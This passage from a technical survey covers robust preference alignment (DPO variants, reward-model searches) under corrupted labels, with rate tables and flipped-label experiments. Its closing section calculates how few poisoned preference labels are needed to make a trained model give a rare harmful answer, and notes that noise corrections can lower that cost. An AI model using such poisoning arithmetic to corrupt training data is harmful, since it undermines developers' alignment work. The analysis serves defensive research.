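| rDPO | Labels, by random flips | α for every policy in the class | None: the gap vanishes as N grows | ρ | One training run |
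| χPO with squared loss | Labels, by Huber contamination | C_avg for the target policy | √ε, improved to ε | Upper bound on ε | One training run with a non-convex loss |

Where the table lists ε, an upper bound on it is enough. Zhang and colleagues showed that no method can work without such a bound when coverage is partial. The table gives the rates for the two searches over rewards and for unilateral coverage as the papers state them, although the printed proofs are incomplete, as described earlier. It omits DPO-COV because its rates cannot hold when an adversary alters a fixed share of the labels, and the distributionally robust variants of DPO because their theorems do not bound the gap.

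### The rates at particular values of ε

| ε | ε·exp(√ln(1/ε)) | √ε | ε^(1/4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| 1% | 0.086 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 0.1% | 0.014 | 0.032 | 0.18 |
| 0.01% | 0.0021 | 0.010 | 0.10 |

The second column is the expression that Mandal and colleagues abbreviate as ε^(1−o(1)). It is barely below √ε at ε = 1% and exceeds √ε when ε is above 1.8%. The full theorem also includes the failure probability δ. With δ = 0.05, the value at ε = 1% rises to 0.14, and the expression is below √ε only when ε is under 0.36%. The nearly proportional rate is therefore better than √ε only for datasets that are quite clean.

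The extra factor exp(√ln(1/ε)) seems to come from the proof. Suppose all difference vectors have length at most 1, and the learner fits the reward by ordinary maximum likelihood without trimming. A single record then contributes a vector of length at most 1 to the gradient, so altering εN records shifts the average gradient at the true weights by at most 2ε. Forged records cannot reduce the curvature of the logistic likelihood, so the curvature in every direction is still at least (ξ − ε)/κ. Apart from sampling error, the fitted weights are therefore at most

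2κε/(ξ − ε)

away from the true ones. For ξ = 0.1, ε = 1% and reward differences of at most 1, this is about 1.1. The printed bound gives about 10 with L = 1, δ = 0.05 and its unknown constant set to 1.

Under uniform coverage with bounded features, the reward fit therefore achieves an error proportional to ε without trimming or using the value of ε. The same argument works for the planner's regression, where each residual is at most of order H. Robust statistics can still improve the constants, and is more important when features have no fixed bound.

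Trimming also biases the estimate when nobody has altered the data. Suppose 80% of clean labels favour an answer, and the learner has unlimited data on this one comparison. With ε set to 5%, it discards the 5% of labels that fit worst, which are all votes for the less popular answer. It estimates the preference as 80/95, or 84%, and the inferred lead rises from 1.39 to 1.67. If an adversary reversed 5% of the labels to make the answer look worse, the estimate is 75/95, or 79%, which is almost right. If the adversary instead made the answer look better, the estimate is 85/95, or 89%.

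### When a bound rules anything out

In the linear setting, a run's total reward is at most H√d in size, so a larger bound on the gap conveys nothing. The bound for the search with average features is νH²d^(3/2)√ε. It is below H√d only if

ε < 1/(νHd)².

The next table gives the corresponding limits for all three single-agent guarantees, with α = ν = κ = 1 and the hidden constants set to 1. For uniform coverage, it uses ξ = 1/(Hd), the best possible value when difference vectors have length at most 1, and omits the factor exp(2L) for now. The record columns show how many records each theorem requires at the limiting value of ε.

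| Guarantee | Largest useful ε, H = 1 and d = 10 | Records required | Largest useful ε, H = d = 10 | Records required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform coverage | 0.9% | 180,000 | 0.001% | 4 × 10¹² |
| Search, values only | 1.5% | 3 × 10¹⁰ | 0.03% | 10¹⁷ |
| Search, with average features | 1% | 10⁸ | 0.01% | 10¹⁴ |

The record counts for uniform coverage cover only the reward fit, with δ = 0.05, and the planner needs on the order of poly(d)/ε² more records. In these examples, the ε^(1/4) guarantee remains useful at higher corruption than the √ε guarantee because its other factors are smaller.

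Realistic values of the omitted factors lower these limits further. For one step and L = 1, exp(2L) is 7.4, which reduces the limit under uniform coverage from 0.9% to 0.09%. For ten steps and L = √10, the factor is about 560, and the limit falls to roughly one record in 800,000. For 100 steps, the factor could reach 500 million.

In the logistic model, κ is at least 4. In their overview, Mandal and colleagues include κ in the √ε guarantee, which divides the limits by at least 16, to 0.06% and 0.0006% or less. Setting ν = 1 is also optimistic. If each of ten actions has its own feature, the data cover all ten evenly, and the target policy always takes the same action, then ν is of order d² = 100. The limit for one step is then one record in a million. Replacing ν with √ν, as the coverage assumption allows, would raise this limit to one in 10,000.

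The sample requirement H^(3/2)d⁵/ε³ for the search with values only is just as demanding. At ε = 1% and with ten features, it is 100 billion records for one step and about 3 trillion for ten steps. In the one-step case, as many planner calls at one second each would take more than 3,000 years. Reward fitting by trimmed likelihood takes less computation. It stops when a round of selecting records and refitting improves the objective by less than ε². Mandal and colleagues bound the number of rounds by order L/ε², which is 10,000 for L = 1 and ε = 1%, though the fit may stop much earlier.

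These figures all come from upper bounds, so they do not predict that a method will fail at higher corruption or with less data. The bounds cover the worst problem and the worst attack, and several steps in the proofs are loose. At H = d = 10 and ε = 0.01%, the √ε guarantee allows a gap of about 32, whereas Zhang and colleagues prove that a gap of order Hdε, or 0.01, is unavoidable. The true worst case could lie anywhere between these values.

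Weng and colleagues' bound for DPO variants is of order e^(2R)·(V/R)·√C_avg·ε, and it is informative when it is below R, the range of the rewards. In the earlier example of 100-token answers, C_avg is about 130, so the bound is informative for ε below about 1.2% when R = V = 1 and below about 0.07% when R = V = 3. If an adversary chooses which records to alter, the bound scales with √ε instead of ε, and the limit for R = V = 1 falls to about 0.014%.

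These methods need much less computation than the searches over rewards. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* reports that the alternating algorithm for R³M, which gives every label its own offset, adds negligible computational overhead to standard RLHF.

### Experiments with flipped labels

Chowdhury and colleagues tested rDPO on the task of continuing film reviews with positive sentiment. Each prompt was the first 20 tokens of a review from the IMDb dataset. They generated four continuations per prompt with gpt2-large, a 2019 language model, and scored them with a separate sentiment classifier that served as the true reward. In each pair, they labeled the higher-scoring continuation as preferred, and they kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1. This left 10,000 pairs for training and 2,000 for evaluation. They then flipped each label with probability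 0.4.

They compared DPO with the two-stage route, whose second stage used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They trained each DPO variant for 1,000 steps, with 16 pairs per step. For the two-stage route, they trained the reward model for 1,000 steps and then ran PPO once through the training data. The table shows the average score of the reviews that the final policies generated.

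| Route | Clean labels | 40% flipped, no correction | Label smoothing | Corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Reward model and PPO | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

Two other preference losses, IPO and SLiC, reached 0.82 and 0.90 on the flipped labels. The corrected methods also scored highest in their own families when Chowdhury and colleagues varied the randomness of the generated text.

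Plain DPO's individual reviews have an average score of 0.88 and a standard deviation of 0.32, close to the maximum of 0.325 possible for that average on a scale from 0 to 1. Reaching the maximum would require every score to be 0 or 1, so plain DPO wrote clearly positive reviews most of the time and clearly negative ones about one time in eight. For rDPO the standard deviation rounds to zero, so almost every review was positive. These standard deviations measure the spread between reviews and do not show how much the results would vary if the researchers repeated the training. During its run, plain DPO's average went from 0.93 after 200 steps to 0.72 after 400 and 0.88 after 600.

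The poor result of label smoothing with DPO fits the theory. At ρ = 0.4, smoothing with the true rate gives the clean loss an average weight of 0.52 and the reversed loss 0.48, so very little of the signal remains. But this calculation does not explain why smoothing improved the two-stage route.

The experiment also shows that a guarantee can require far more data than is needed in practice. Chowdhury and colleagues consider a relative condition number of order d reasonable. For log-linear policies with d = α = 10, β = B = 1, and features of length at most 1 and rewards of at most 1, their theorem requires about 32 million clean pairs for a gap of 0.1, or about 800 million pairs at ρ = 0.4, ignoring constants. The experiment needed no more than 10,000 noisy pairs, which are equivalent to 400 clean ones by the theorem's factor of 25, and rDPO reached 0.99 after 200 steps.

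The task was probably easy, because sentiment alone decides every comparison. The data cover sentiment thoroughly, and a policy can learn it from all prompts at once. Even an adversary who chose which 40% of labels to reverse would leave 60% correct overall. To do more damage than random flips, the adversary would have to exploit differences between prompts that the policy can recognise. Random flips do not exploit these differences, so the experiment does not test a worst-case guarantee.

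In a second experiment, Chowdhury and colleagues used Anthropic's helpful-harmless dataset without adding any flips. For each prompt in the dataset, annotators chose the more helpful or more harmless of two answers. The true flip rate is unknown, so they tried ρ = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and chose 0.1, which gave the best accuracy on part of the test set. A larger language model then compared each policy's answers with those the annotators had preferred. The judge was Llama-2-13b-chat for gpt2-large and GPT-4 for Llama-2-7b. The table gives the percentage improvement in win rate over the model before preference training.

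| Method | gpt2-large | Llama-2-7b |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 22.2 | 45.8 |
| Label smoothing, ρ = 0.1 | 18.3 | 39.2 |
| rDPO, ρ = 0.1 | 24.3 | 51.2 |

The methods rank in the same order for both models, but the evidence that rDPO helps with ordinary annotation errors is modest. rDPO and plain DPO differ by 2.1 and 5.4 points, and the table gives no margins of error. Tuning ρ on test data may also have favoured rDPO slightly, since plain DPO has no such setting. The Llama 2 models date from 2023, and these results may not carry over to current language models, which are far more capable.

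There is less evidence for the methods that protect against altered trajectories. Mandal and colleagues mention preliminary simulations in a large grid world with linear rewards, but they report no results in their main text or conference slides. In a version of the paper dated July 2026, they still describe tests on practical systems, such as fine-tuning large language models, as future work. The experiments of Ye and Yang on simulated walking and running include corrupted transitions, but the data contain scalar rewards instead of preferences.

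### The cost of an attack on each route

An attacker cares most about how many records they must corrupt to produce a particular behaviour. Zhou, Wu and Orabona analyse the two-stage route and DPO together for linear models with corrupted labels in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*. A simple example shows that an attacker can need the same number of false labels on both routes, and that the penalty for straying from π₀ matters more than the choice of route.

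Suppose a prompt has two answers, π₀ gives each with probability 1/2, and 80% of n genuine labels favour the better one. The attacker adds false labels for the worse answer. The learner has plenty of data and can fit this prompt separately. If a two-stage learner simply picks the answer with the higher fitted reward, the attacker needs just over 0.6n false labels to give the worse answer a majority.

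With a penalty of strength β, a small lead changes the policy only slightly. If the attacker wants the learner to choose the worse answer with probability 1 − η, the labels must suggest a lead of β log((1 − η)/η). This requires

m = n·[0.8·(1 + ((1 − η)/η)^β) − 1]

added labels. The formula applies equally to DPO and to a two-stage learner that solves the same penalised problem exactly, because both arrive at the same policy.

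| How often the policy should give the worse answer | No penalty | β = 0.1 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.6n | 0.8n | 7n |
| 99% | 0.6n | 1.1n | 79n |
| 99.9% | 0.6n | 1.4n | 799n |

For small η, the cost grows roughly like η^(−β). A strong penalty therefore makes extreme behaviour hard to induce but also limits how much the learner can gain from genuine preferences, while a weak penalty offers little protection.

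Corrections for random noise can reduce the number of false labels an attacker needs. With β = 1 and a goal of 90%, the share of labels favouring the better answer must fall to 10% under plain DPO. Under rDPO with ρ = 0.1, it only has to fall to 18%, because the correction turns 18% into 10%. The attacker then needs about 3.4n false labels instead of 7n. Label smoothing with the same ρ keeps the inferred preference for the better answer from falling below 10%, so no number of false labels can push the policy beyond 90%.

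An attacker needs to reverse far fewer labels when the target answer is rare. Suppose π₀ gives a harmful answer with probability 1/10,000, and the dataset has a million pairs for this prompt. About 200 of them include the harmful answer, and people prefer the alternative in 80% of those. With β = 0.1, reversing about 103 labels, or about one in 10,000, is enough to make the trained policy give the harmful answer half of the time. This number is again the same for plain DPO and for a penalised two-stage learner without pessimism.

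Pessimism can block this attack. In the earlier example, which used the same numbers, χPO gave the rare answer only about 0.1% of the time, and this limit holds however many labels the attacker reverses. A two-stage learner that allows for ε = 1% treats all 200 relevant comparisons as possibly forged, so it has no reliable evidence in favour of the answer.

If the planner in the two-stage route learns transitions from the data, the attacker can forge those too, as in the earlier example with two doors. This attack doesn't apply to DPO when a language model's answer counts as a single action.
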